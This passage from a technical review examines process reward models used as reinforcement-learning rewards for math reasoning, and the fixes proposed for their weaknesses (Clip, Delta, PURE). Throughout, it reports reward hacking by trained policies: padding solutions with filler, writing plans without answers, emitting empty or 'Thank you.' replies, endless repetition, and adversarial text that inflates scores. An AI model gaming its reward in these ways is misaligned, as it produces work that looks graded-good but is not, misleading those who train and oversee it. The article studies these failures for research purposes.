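Another repair is to subtract a fixed penalty c for each step. With c = 0.5, the right solution in the example totals 6.5 and the padded one 5.5, which looks like a success. But each filler step still earns 0.4, so three more of them put the wrong solution ahead again. To make filler scoring 0.9 unprofitable, c has to exceed 0.9, and then every real step in the example loses reward too. The policy would do best to give its answer in as few steps as possible. (Gao, Xu and colleagues call their penalty constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step's position. Under that version filler eventually stops paying,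 though long solutions lose reward for their later steps whether or not those steps are useful.)

They tested these repairs on a solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards. They padded it by adding nonsense steps at the end, repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the final sentence, then compared its total reward with the original's. With a length penalty, the solutions padded with nonsense steps or repeated middle steps still earned far more than the original. With enough repetitions of the final sentence, the padded solution earned more under both averaging and the length penalty.

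Real training runs show the same weakness in averaging. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on a reward that combined two judgements by a PRM:

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

The policy learned to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. One problem took it 19 steps early in training and 39 steps later. If one step in each version is wrong, the share of correct steps rises from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only about 0.01 to the reward. GRPO can amplify this small difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the solutions in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO rescales those differences to a standard deviation of 1. Rewarding the share of correct steps gave the lowest accuracy of the four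 ways of using the PRM that Rahman and colleagues compared.

Dividing by the number of steps can also produce the opposite failure. In another of their reward designs, each of a solution's K steps earned 1/K if correct and −1/K if not. Training then subtracted the mean step reward μ of the whole group from every step, divided by the standard deviation σ, and summed the results from each step onward. Under this reward, the policy ended up putting its entire solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues blame the division by K, which dilutes the reward of each step, but subtracting the mean adds to the problem. A solution with K correct steps has a normalised total of

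K · (1/K − μ)/σ = (1 − Kμ)/σ

If μ is 0.2, this is 0.8/σ for one step, 0.2/σ for four steps and −1/σ for ten, so among equally correct solutions, those with more steps earn less.

Later work, including *PRPO* (2026), also reports weak results for averaging step scores. In *PRPO*, using the average PRM score as the outcome reward usually led to lower accuracy than plain GRPO on two recent sets of competition problems.

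### Clip and Delta

The two rules that Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed both put a ceiling on what a solution can earn from its steps. The Clip rule chooses a threshold η and pays each step

min(score − η, 0)

A step that scores below the threshold η loses the difference, and all other steps earn 0. With η = 0.85, the step in the example that scored 0.8 loses 0.05, and the rest, including the ten filler steps, earn 0. Filler that scores 0.13, like the fragments in the sequence problem, would lose 0.72 per step.

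The Delta rule pays each step the difference between its own score and the next step's:

score(k) − score(k+1)

The last step earns no step reward, because the correctness reward already covers it, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score. The right solution's steps therefore earn 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0. The other scores cancel, so the total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding filler does not change it.

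The totals for the two solutions under each rule, including the weight of 5 for a right answer, are:

| Rule for step scores | Right solution | Wrong solution with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.50 | 12.50 |
| Average | 5.88 | 0.89 |
| Clip, η = 0.85 | 4.95 | −0.05 |
| Delta | 5.90 | 0.90 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5.00 | 0.00 |

Clip depends on choosing the threshold η well. If η is too low, Clip doesn't penalize filler that scores above it, so only the KL penalty and the length limit discourage padding. If η is too high, genuine steps lose reward and the policy can learn to skip them.

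### Why Delta rewards a falling score

Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the opposite sign. Shaping rewards a step for raising the score, whereas Delta gives a step more reward when the next step scores lower. In the example, the second step receives 0.1 only because the third step scores lower.

This makes more sense once the rewards are added up from a given step onward, as PPO does. For a solution with K steps, the step rewards from step k onward are

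[score(k) − score(k+1)] + [score(k+1) − score(k+2)] + … + score(K−1) + 0 = score(k)

So the return from each step before the last is its own score plus the correctness reward, and the return from the last step is the correctness reward alone. A theorem in the paper's appendix gives the same result. Because Delta leaves the scores of later steps out of a step's return, filler can no longer raise the returns of the steps before it.

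The return also shows why Delta lacks shaping's guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Under shaping with a final potential of zero, the potential acts only as a baseline. Under Delta, the extra term in the return is the score of the step the policy is about to write, so training favours steps that the PRM scores highly. This can change the best policy, but it also lets the policy learn things from the PRM that it wouldn't learn from the correctness reward alone.

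Under Delta, a high score at step k+1 lowers the reward at step k. Policy-gradient methods normally leave this effect out, because a step's return excludes earlier rewards, which the step usually cannot change. If training counted the effect, each later step's score would cancel, and only the first step's score would matter. Training therefore does not simply maximise the total in the table. The updates push for high scores at every step except the last, while the total depends on the first step and the answer.

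Delta alone still leaves some incentive to pad. Suppose the policy is ready to give its final answer. If it writes one more filler step first, its return is 0.9 higher than if it finishes now. Tests that compare the totals of whole solutions, like the baseball card test, cannot detect this. Applying Clip first removes the incentive, because filler then earns at most zero. This may be one reason to combine the two rules.

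### How much the repaired scores added

Gao, Xu and colleagues compared the rules by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model for five passes through the data. They also tried normalising the step scores as in *DeepSeekMath*. The table gives accuracy on MATH, both for the most probable answer and for answers sampled at random:

| Reward | Most probable answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
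| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With raw step scores, after 1 pass | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With normalised step scores, after 2 passes | 29.66% | 27.14% |
| With normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.36% | 12.84% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse. Clip and Delta both prevented it, which is the clearest result of the experiment.

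The benefit over the correctness reward alone is much smaller. With both rules, accuracy on the most probable answer was 0.86 points higher, or 43 more of the 5,000 test problems. The correctness reward accounts for about 87% of the total improvement over the starting model. Increasing the batch from 1,024 to 8,192 solutions, with the correctness reward only, raised accuracy from 29.12% to 30.58%, a larger gain than the PRM provided.

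Results were similar for five other Qwen models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six, adding the step rewards changed accuracy on the most probable answer by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with an average of +0.36. The results have no error bars, and differences of this size on one model could easily be noise. The gains on sampled answers are more convincing. All six models improved, by 0.41 to 1.84 points, with an average of 1.24.

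The step scores seem to have made these models more reliable without teaching them to solve many new problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose by less than half a percentage point for four models, stayed the same for one and fell slightly for one. After clipping, the PRM's signal is mostly a penalty for steps that look wrong, which fits this result. Such a penalty can discourage careless errors, but it gives no extra reward for finding a useful new step. Gao, Xu and colleagues used PRMs no larger than the policies they trained, and expected more powerful reward models to bring greater benefits.

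### What later work found

Padding has continued to appear in later experiments. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists meaningless repetition and extraneous reasoning among the common forms of reward hacking. Padding also has causes other than summing. *PAPO* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on a language model's judgement of its reasoning. After 1,000 training steps, the model solved 2.4% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Its solutions to an easier number theory problem were correct but padded. On a harder one, its three attempts ran to 3,072 tokens and drifted into filler, and none was correct.

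Rahman and colleagues saw an even simpler form of padding when their only reward was the PRM's score for the whole solution, with no format check. The policy attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the PRM gave the whole text the top score. Accuracy fell almost to zero. Limiting the sum of step scores cannot prevent this, because the reward did not add up step scores.

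Some later methods choose step rewards so that padding can't build up a high total. Under the progress reward of Setlur and colleagues, a step that changes nothing earns about zero. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses potential-based shaping with its usual sign to derive a step reward of log(1 − h), where h is the predicted chance that the step makes the solution's first fatal mistake. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so extra steps can't raise the total. In the paper's reinforcement-learning runs with earlier kinds of reward model, the reward kept rising while accuracy declined.

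There is also evidence that summing can be useful when the PRM is applied only to some problems. Agrawal and colleagues use a PRM only when every sampled solution to a problem fails, and they credit each step with its own score plus all later ones. When they credited each step with only its own score, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.4% on a MATH test set and from 27.7% to 21.7% on AMC problems. When they kept the sum but used the PRM on every problem, accuracy on the two tests fell much further, to 34.0% and 7.2%. Later scores may therefore help show whether a step was useful, even though it is dangerous to use them as a reward on every problem.

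Agrawal and colleagues also prove that their advantages do not change if a policy shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a problem by the same amounts. This rules out some kinds of hacking but not padding. If one wrong solution in a group adds ten filler steps, its sums rise while the other solutions' sums stay the same, so its early steps gain an advantage.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, came closer to testing the credit that Delta produces. They also used PRMs only when every solution failed, but credited each step with just its own score. They compared seven PRMs on six mathematics benchmarks. Plain GRPO averaged 63.0%, four of the PRMs did worse, two did better by at most 0.3 points, and their own PRM reached 65.4%. Their PRM predicts how likely a step is to introduce an error and how likely it is to repair an earlier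 one.

The 2.4-point gain comes entirely from AIME, a small set of competition problems, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five benchmarks, the best PRM averaged about 0.2 points below plain GRPO. The PRM could still help on hard problems, where failed groups are most common, but one small benchmark is limited evidence.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that step rewards gave no useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. The experiments covered several ways to divide solutions into steps, to combine step and outcome rewards, and to score the steps, using language-model judges, rules and measures of the policy's uncertainty. Rewards that seemed plausible for one kind of problem, such as linear algebra, did not carry over to another, such as logical inference.

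## What happens when the worst step sets the reward?

One invalid step makes a chain of reasoning invalid, so developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. In training, however, they usually add the scores up. Cheng and colleagues blamed this mismatch for much of the reward hacking that PRMs cause. Their method, PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning), trains the policy on the lowest score instead of the sum.

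### The min-form return

Let r₁, …, r_n be the PRM's scores for the n steps of a solution, and let step w have the lowest score. PURE's return from step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they do not affect the solution's lowest score.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale the scores and then sum them as usual:

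r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The weight on each score is a softmax of the negative scores, so the lowest score gets the most weight. Lowering the temperature T concentrates more of the weight on that score. As T approaches 0, the worst step gets all the weight, and the sum of the rescaled scores from step t onward approaches G_t. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1.

Suppose the policy writes "Maya buys 4 pens at 3 dollars", "4 × 3 = 14", "20 − 14 = 6", and the PRM scores these steps 0.8, −0.4 and 0.6. (PURE's PRM can give negative scores.)

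| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Return from summed scores | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled score, T = 0.1 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| PURE return, T = 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| PURE return, T = 1 | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.13 |

Summing the step rewards gives the wrong multiplication a positive return, because the subtraction after it scores well. PURE with T = 1 avoids that, but its weights are so even that the whole solution still has a slightly positive return.

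The weights add up to 1, so a solution's total is a weighted average of its step scores and stays between the lowest and highest score, however many steps there are. Padding cannot raise the minimum, but at T = 0.1 the total only approximates the minimum, so padding can still raise the total slightly. The correct solution from the padding example, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, has a PURE total of 0.85, and ten filler steps scored 0.9 would raise it to 0.88. Under summing, the same filler adds 9 points.

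Multiplying the step scores would also penalise a single bad step. In an earlier write-up, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected this method because it cannot handle negative scores and because the product shrinks towards zero in long solutions. For example, twenty steps that each score 0.9 have a product of about 0.12.

Using the minimum loses some of the precision of step labels. In the example, the correct first step gets the same return of −0.40 as the mistake that follows it, much as it would under an outcome reward.

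### Why summing rewarded plans without solutions

Cheng and colleagues show the step scores for one wrong solution from training. The problem was about rotating a complex number. The solution's first three steps are "thinking", which sets out an approach, and the other six carry it out.

| Step | PRM score | Return from summed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
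| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

If we ignore the baseline, an update on these returns makes the thinking steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, including the two that the PRM scored highly. Stopping after step 3 would have earned 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt. Policies trained this way learned to write plans without ever solving the problem. When asked for the value of a trigonometric expression, one policy wrote seven steps with headings such as "Convert Cotangent Terms to Tangent Terms" and never calculated a number.

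With PURE's rescaling at T = 0.1, the first five steps of the rotation solution all have a return of about −0.66, so the failed attempt no longer raises the return of the thinking steps before it. This stops training from reinforcing the plan inside a wrong solution. But PURE does not make an unfinished solution score badly, because a reply with only the three thinking steps would still have a minimum of 0.75.

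### Results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on the human step labels of PRM800K. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem and a KL penalty weight of 0.001. They computed the baseline with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each solution with the average of the others in its group. One version used only the PRM, another used only verifiable rewards, and a third used the PRM on every problem plus a verifiable reward on 800 of them.

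The collapse at step 25 under summed scores, mentioned earlier, occurred with or without the 800 known answers. By step 80 the average benchmark score was around 30%, well below the starting model's 39.5%. The min-form versions remained stable for over 200 steps and reached these accuracies:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
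| None (starting model) | 71.8% | 29.8% | 35.1% | 13.3% | 47.5% | 39.5% |
| Verifiable only | 79.4% | 36.8% | 41.8% | 23.3% | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| PRM only, min-form | 81.8% | 38.2% | 44.7% | 16.7% | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus 800 answers | 82.6% | 37.1% | 44.1% | 20.0% | 82.5% | 53.3% |

The five scores in the PRM-only row average 48.3%, not the reported 49.3%, so either the average or one of the scores appears to be wrong. If the scores are right, the PRM matched verifiable rewards but did not beat them. That would still be a good result for training without known answers.

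The runs with a PRM also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500 as runs with verifiable rewards. The saving in computation would be smaller, because the PRM has to score every solution.

The PRM-only run performed well until about step 270, when its PRM reward rose while its share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in every PRM-only experiment. The run with 800 known answers stayed stable for all 500 steps.

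### The gain from known answers

The 800 answers raised the average to 53.3%, 5 points above verifiable rewards alone. AMC23 accounts for 4.5 of those points. It has only 40 problems, and the model got nine more of them right, with a single attempt at each. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose only from 45.3% to about 46%. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favours lucky results on small tests.

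The public training record, *Logs of PURE*, gives further reason to doubt the size of this gain. AMC23 accuracy was 65.0% with 80 known answers, 82.5% with 800 and 72.5% with 8,000. If the known answers caused the gain, it would be odd for accuracy to fall when their number rose from 800 to 8,000. The average on the other four benchmarks varied much less, from 44.1% to 46.0%.

Results for two other models are more convincing. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, training with the PRM and a tenth of the answers scored 3.8 points higher than training with all the answers and no PRM. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain was 2.7 points. AMC23 contributed 1 point of the first gain and none of the second.

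The logs also include a case where summing worked. When all 8,000 answers were known, training on summed scores was stable and reached an average of 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the minimum. But in the experiments by Gao, Xu and colleagues, summed scores ruined training even though every problem had a known answer. One possible reason for the difference is that their PRM gave filler small positive scores, while PURE's can score a bad step below zero.

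### One giant step

The baseline caused a different hack. In one variant, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions in the group from every step's reward. Under PURE, a solution's rescaled scores add up to roughly its minimum score however many steps it has, but the total subtracted grows with the number of steps. This penalised solutions with more steps, much as it did in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

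Suppose the baseline is 0.15 per step and each solution's worst step scores 0.6. The first-step advantage is 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 for a one-step solution, 0 for a four-step solution, and −0.6 for an eight-step solution.

The training code starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example it put a whole geometry solution into a single step and gave the length of a triangle's median as √545, when the correct length is 30. The PRM then gave one score for the whole solution instead of checking each part of the reasoning separately.

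Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting a single baseline from each token's return, so that the baseline no longer accumulates over steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that they also normalised this baseline by the maximum generation length instead of each solution's actual length, to avoid favouring short solutions.

Using the minimum step score as the reward can favour solutions with fewer steps, even with a suitable baseline, because each extra step adds another chance of a low score. If each step independently has a 10% chance of a low score, a one-step solution avoids low scores 90% of the time and a ten-step solution 35% of the time.

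### Empty and irrelevant replies

The most common hack in PRM-only training, and the one behind the failure at step 270, was a reply such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or an empty reply. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the PRM scoring each step using only the problem and the text so far. A polite phrase contains no mathematical mistake and could come before a sound solution, so it can score well. If the reply then ends, no later step can lower the minimum score.

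Checking the final answer can fix this, because the reply doesn't contain one. Combining step scores differently cannot, since there is only one score. Cheng and colleagues also suggest generative PRMs, which would use a language model to write out an assessment, but did not test any.

Their claim that this hack is inevitable with current PRMs seems too strong. A PRM that scores steps from left to right could still learn to give "Thank you." a low score if its training data marked steps that make no progress as bad.

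### Right answers with endless repetition

Adding rewards based on known answers introduced a different failure. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the PRM and some verifiable rewards, this time doubling the weight of the PRM's scores. Up to step 360, some wrong solutions were long and repetitive, but this did no visible damage. At step 361, highly repetitive solutions began to appear among those that the answer check marked correct. Rewards and accuracy collapsed at step 365. Each step updated the policy once, so the collapse took no more than five updates.

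An answer check depends only on the final answer, so a solution can get the full reward while repeating itself up to the length limit. The verifiable part of the reward then gives every repeated token the same positive advantage. Taking the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because a correct step can score just as well when repeated. Cheng and colleagues note that the PRM's training data contained no such repetition.

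They tried giving these solutions a reward of 0, using a detector for repeated strings, but this did not help much because the policy switched to near-synonyms that the detector missed. The timing strongly suggests that the falsely accepted solutions caused the collapse. However, this was a single run that gave the PRM reward unusually heavy weight, and the detector did not remove all of these solutions.

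### Independent tests in 2026

Three groups tested parts of PURE in 2026, although none repeated its comparison of summing step rewards with taking their minimum. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran PURE's code with three random seeds. Their first PRM was trained on the same human labels as PURE's but started from a different model. When they used this PRM to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model hacked it in fewer than 50 updates and ended up writing empty or nearly empty replies, which earned a reward of about 0.65.

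Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the hacking. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hacking began earlier with the answers than without them. So the remedy that kept PURE's own run stable does not work reliably with other PRMs.

They trained their second PRM without human labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step was correct. With this PRM and no known answers, both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training without signs of hacking. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3% accuracy on three benchmarks, compared with 52.6% when trained with verifiable rewards. The smaller model averaged 47.3%, compared with 43.2%. This is the best independent evidence that min-form training can work with a PRM alone.

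The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still hacked the second PRM, after about 100 updates. It wrote one correct opening step and stopped. The examples Gadetsky and colleagues print scored between 0.94 and 0.99. They then trained a third PRM by the same method as the first, but on labels produced by the second. With this PRM, the policy put a complete solution into one long step, so the form of the hack depended mainly on the PRM's labels. This weakens the claim that the PRM's architecture makes empty replies inevitable, and it shows that an unsuitable baseline is not the only cause of one-step solutions.

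Comparisons with plain GRPO are less favourable. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, used PURE with a different PRM and averaged the best checkpoints of three runs over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | PURE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 48.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4% | 37.4% |

Chen and colleagues averaged scores over eight answers per problem on AMC23. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PURE beat GRPO by 3.5 points, far less than its 22.5-point lead over verifiable rewards in the original experiment. They suggest that the PRM's scores became less accurate as the policy changed, especially for the 14-billion-parameter model, but they did not test this. They were also promoting a rival method, and PURE might have done better with its own PRM or more tuning.

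In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used PURE's own PRM to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a newer and smaller model, without known answers. Accuracy on MATH problems rose from 53.1% to 55.2% by training step 20, then fell to zero by about step 40. Two other PRMs also led to collapse within 40 steps. Ye and colleagues do not specify how they combined the step scores, so this result is stronger evidence against relying on the PRM alone than against using the lowest step score as the reward.

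## Why can a good grader of steps be a poor training target?

A PRM that picks good solutions out of a batch can still ruin a model trained on its scores. Lightman and colleagues' PRM selected solutions well in 2023, but when other researchers used PRM scores as rewards, accuracy often collapsed. This is partly because training is much more likely than selection to expose a grader's mistakes. Good selection is also weaker evidence of good step-checking than it seems.

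### Selection and training

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a model's outputs is an empty reply that a PRM scores near 1. A test that picks the best of 8 solutions to each of 500 problems draws 4,000 outputs, so the chance that it includes an empty reply is only 4%. Training runs draw far more outputs. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run with 512 outputs for each of 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million in all. That run used no PRM, but a run of the same size with this model would produce about 53 empty replies even if the policy never changed.

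Training with a PRM as the reward would also make such replies more common, as with the line "I have checked this twice" in the earlier example. When a PRM is only used to select solutions, picking a bad one results in a wrong answer to that problem but doesn't change how the model approaches the next.

The outputs also differ, because those graded in selection usually resemble the serious attempts that the PRM learned from, while training moves the policy away from such attempts.

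Step-by-step search falls between the two, because it uses the PRM's scores repeatedly within one solution. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied beam search, which extends several partial solutions and keeps the highest-scoring ones after each step. In one case, a step required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. The PRM gave this step a score of 0.973, and the search ended in a wrong answer.

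### "Reward Under Attack"

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two kinds of PRM under increasing pressure. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Alibaba, looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

They began with controlled edits, which GPT-4o made to existing solutions or their questions. Rephrasing a solution, reordering it within steps, or making it longer or shorter barely affected the scores, as it should. Edits that broke the match between question and solution, or put a false assumption into the reasoning, had uneven effects. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter PRMs:

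| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

According to the paper's text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalised swapped questions, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly missed them. The averages indicate the opposite, so it is unclear which PRM handles this case better. Both the text and the averages show that a solution to the wrong question can keep a high score.

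Next, the researchers searched for short pieces of text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. The text they found for the smallest Skywork PRM, which has 1.5 billion parameters, raised the average score on new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search raised scores only a little for the larger Skywork PRM and not at all for the Qwen PRM.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. Under the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. Under the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy's entire output had become one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. Like the empty replies under PURE, that sentence contains no mathematical mistake.

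The Qwen PRM had resisted the search for score-raising text, but this did not protect it in training, where the policy could leave out the solution entirely. The search could only add text to a wrong solution.

#### How much of the gain was style?

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the Skywork reward had improved the reasoning or only the wording, using problems from AIME 2025, which the policy had not trained on. The starting policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, which is 43% of the 0.395 gain, to style.

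The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing preserves a solution's structure, including any needless elaboration, which the PRM may also overrate.

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the Skywork score by only 0.02 on average. That test used the larger Skywork PRM, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that wording affected the score mainly after training had pushed the model toward wording that the PRM overrates. A robustness test on ordinary solutions would not have revealed this.

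#### What the low accuracy shows

The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence about the PRMs, because a 1.5-billion-parameter policy can hardly solve any AIME problems. There were few correct solutions to reinforce, so even a perfect check of the final answer might not have helped much. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on early models with 7 and 16 billion parameters also brought no meaningful gains on AIME. Training the same policy with a correctness reward would have shown how much it could learn, but Tiwari and colleagues report no such run.

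An accurate PRM would have given such a weak policy low rewards. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, so its average score should have been near 0.03 when the policy's accuracy was 3%. The average was above 0.8, so the PRM was badly wrong about the solutions the policy had learned to write.

The Qwen PRM's score of 1.0 is harder to call a mistake, because the PRM is meant to find errors and the policy's one sentence has none. A grader can therefore score every step correctly and still be a poor training target, since a reply can be free of errors without solving the problem.

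Results on easier problems also suggest that the difficulty of AIME was not the main cause. Agrawal and colleagues trained the same policy with the same Qwen PRM on MATH, where the policy often finds a correct solution. When they optimised a single score computed from the PRM's step scores, that score rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. The collapse that Ye and colleagues saw under another PRM, described earlier, also happened on MATH.

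### Where step labels go wrong

Some of a PRM's mistakes come from its training labels. The usual automatic method labels a step by whether continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a continuation can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one.

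Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 10% of continuations succeed. All eight continuations then fail 43% of the time, and the method labels the step "wrong". A mistaken step from which 10% of continuations recover has the same odds, so the method cannot distinguish it from the correct step and labels it "correct" 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on three kinds of labels and tested each PRM in two ways. In the selection test, the PRM chose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. In ProcessBench, the PRM had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions.

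| Source of labels | Training examples | Accuracy when selecting | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Of the three PRMs, the one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at selection. The selection scores were close, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%, so the reversed ranking may not mean much. But developers who tested only selection would have had no reason to prefer the human labels, even though those labels made the PRM far better at checking steps.

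Selection tests check only the final answer, so a PRM can do worse on them by correctly giving a low score to a right answer with flawed reasoning. Most PRMs rarely detect such flaws. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels found the error 3.8% of the time on average, and the one trained on human labels found it 38.2% of the time. Four public PRMs were partly scoring outcomes, since they gave more than 40% of solutions their lowest score on the last step, which usually states the answer.

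To clean the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where the sampled continuations and a language-model judge identified the same first error, which was about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. They used the filter to build Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. It also scored 67.6% when used to select among answers, beating majority voting.

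This same PRM gave full marks to the one-sentence reply in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. The PRM was among the best open graders of its size in early 2025. Cleaner labels help a PRM find errors, but the reply contained none, so cleaner labels alone do not make a PRM safe to train against.

Another way to improve the labels is to measure how much a step changes the chance of success. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. In the earlier example, "4 + 3 = 7" lowered the chance of solving Maya's problem from 0.5 to 0.1. The ratio is 0.2, so the step is labeled wrong even if some continuations still reach the right answer. The restatement "Maya bought 4 pens" left the chance at 0.9, so its ratio is 1 and it is labeled correct. Zhao and colleagues also tried labeling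 a step correct only if it raised the chance of success, but this worked less well. Because the 0.8 threshold accepts steps that leave the chance unchanged, it may still teach a PRM to give filler high scores.

### Familiar patterns

A PRM can also score well in tests by recognising what good solutions usually look like. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed parts of the reward model's input and measured how well it still chose among solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for two pairs of policy and PRM:

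| What the PRM received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, best of 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 31.1% |
| Solution with another problem's question | 65.4% | 23.2% |

Without the question, both PRMs kept at least about four-fifths of the gain from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent and follows a familiar pattern, and may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying them.

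The result also has a more benign explanation, which is that solutions usually repeat the numbers in the question, so removing the question may remove little information. The question did affect the PRMs' scores when it was present. With the Llama model, a mismatched question eliminated the whole gain, and changing the numbers in a question disturbed the scores more than removing it did. Similarly, among the edits Tiwari and colleagues tested, changing numbers caused the largest drops.

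Song and colleagues suggest that the preference for familiar patterns comes from annotators who favour certain stock phrases or step lengths. They identified features in a PRM that were more active on highly scored wrong steps than on normal ones, and averaged out the influence of those features on the score. This improved accuracy in beam search without retraining the PRM, while changing random features had little effect. The results support their explanation, but Song and colleagues did not test whether the adjusted scores would remain reliable as a training reward.

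Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* that PRMs tend to select responses with similar underlying patterns. This preference can help in selection, because familiar-looking solutions are often right, but the Skywork run suggests that it is risky in training.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process rewards

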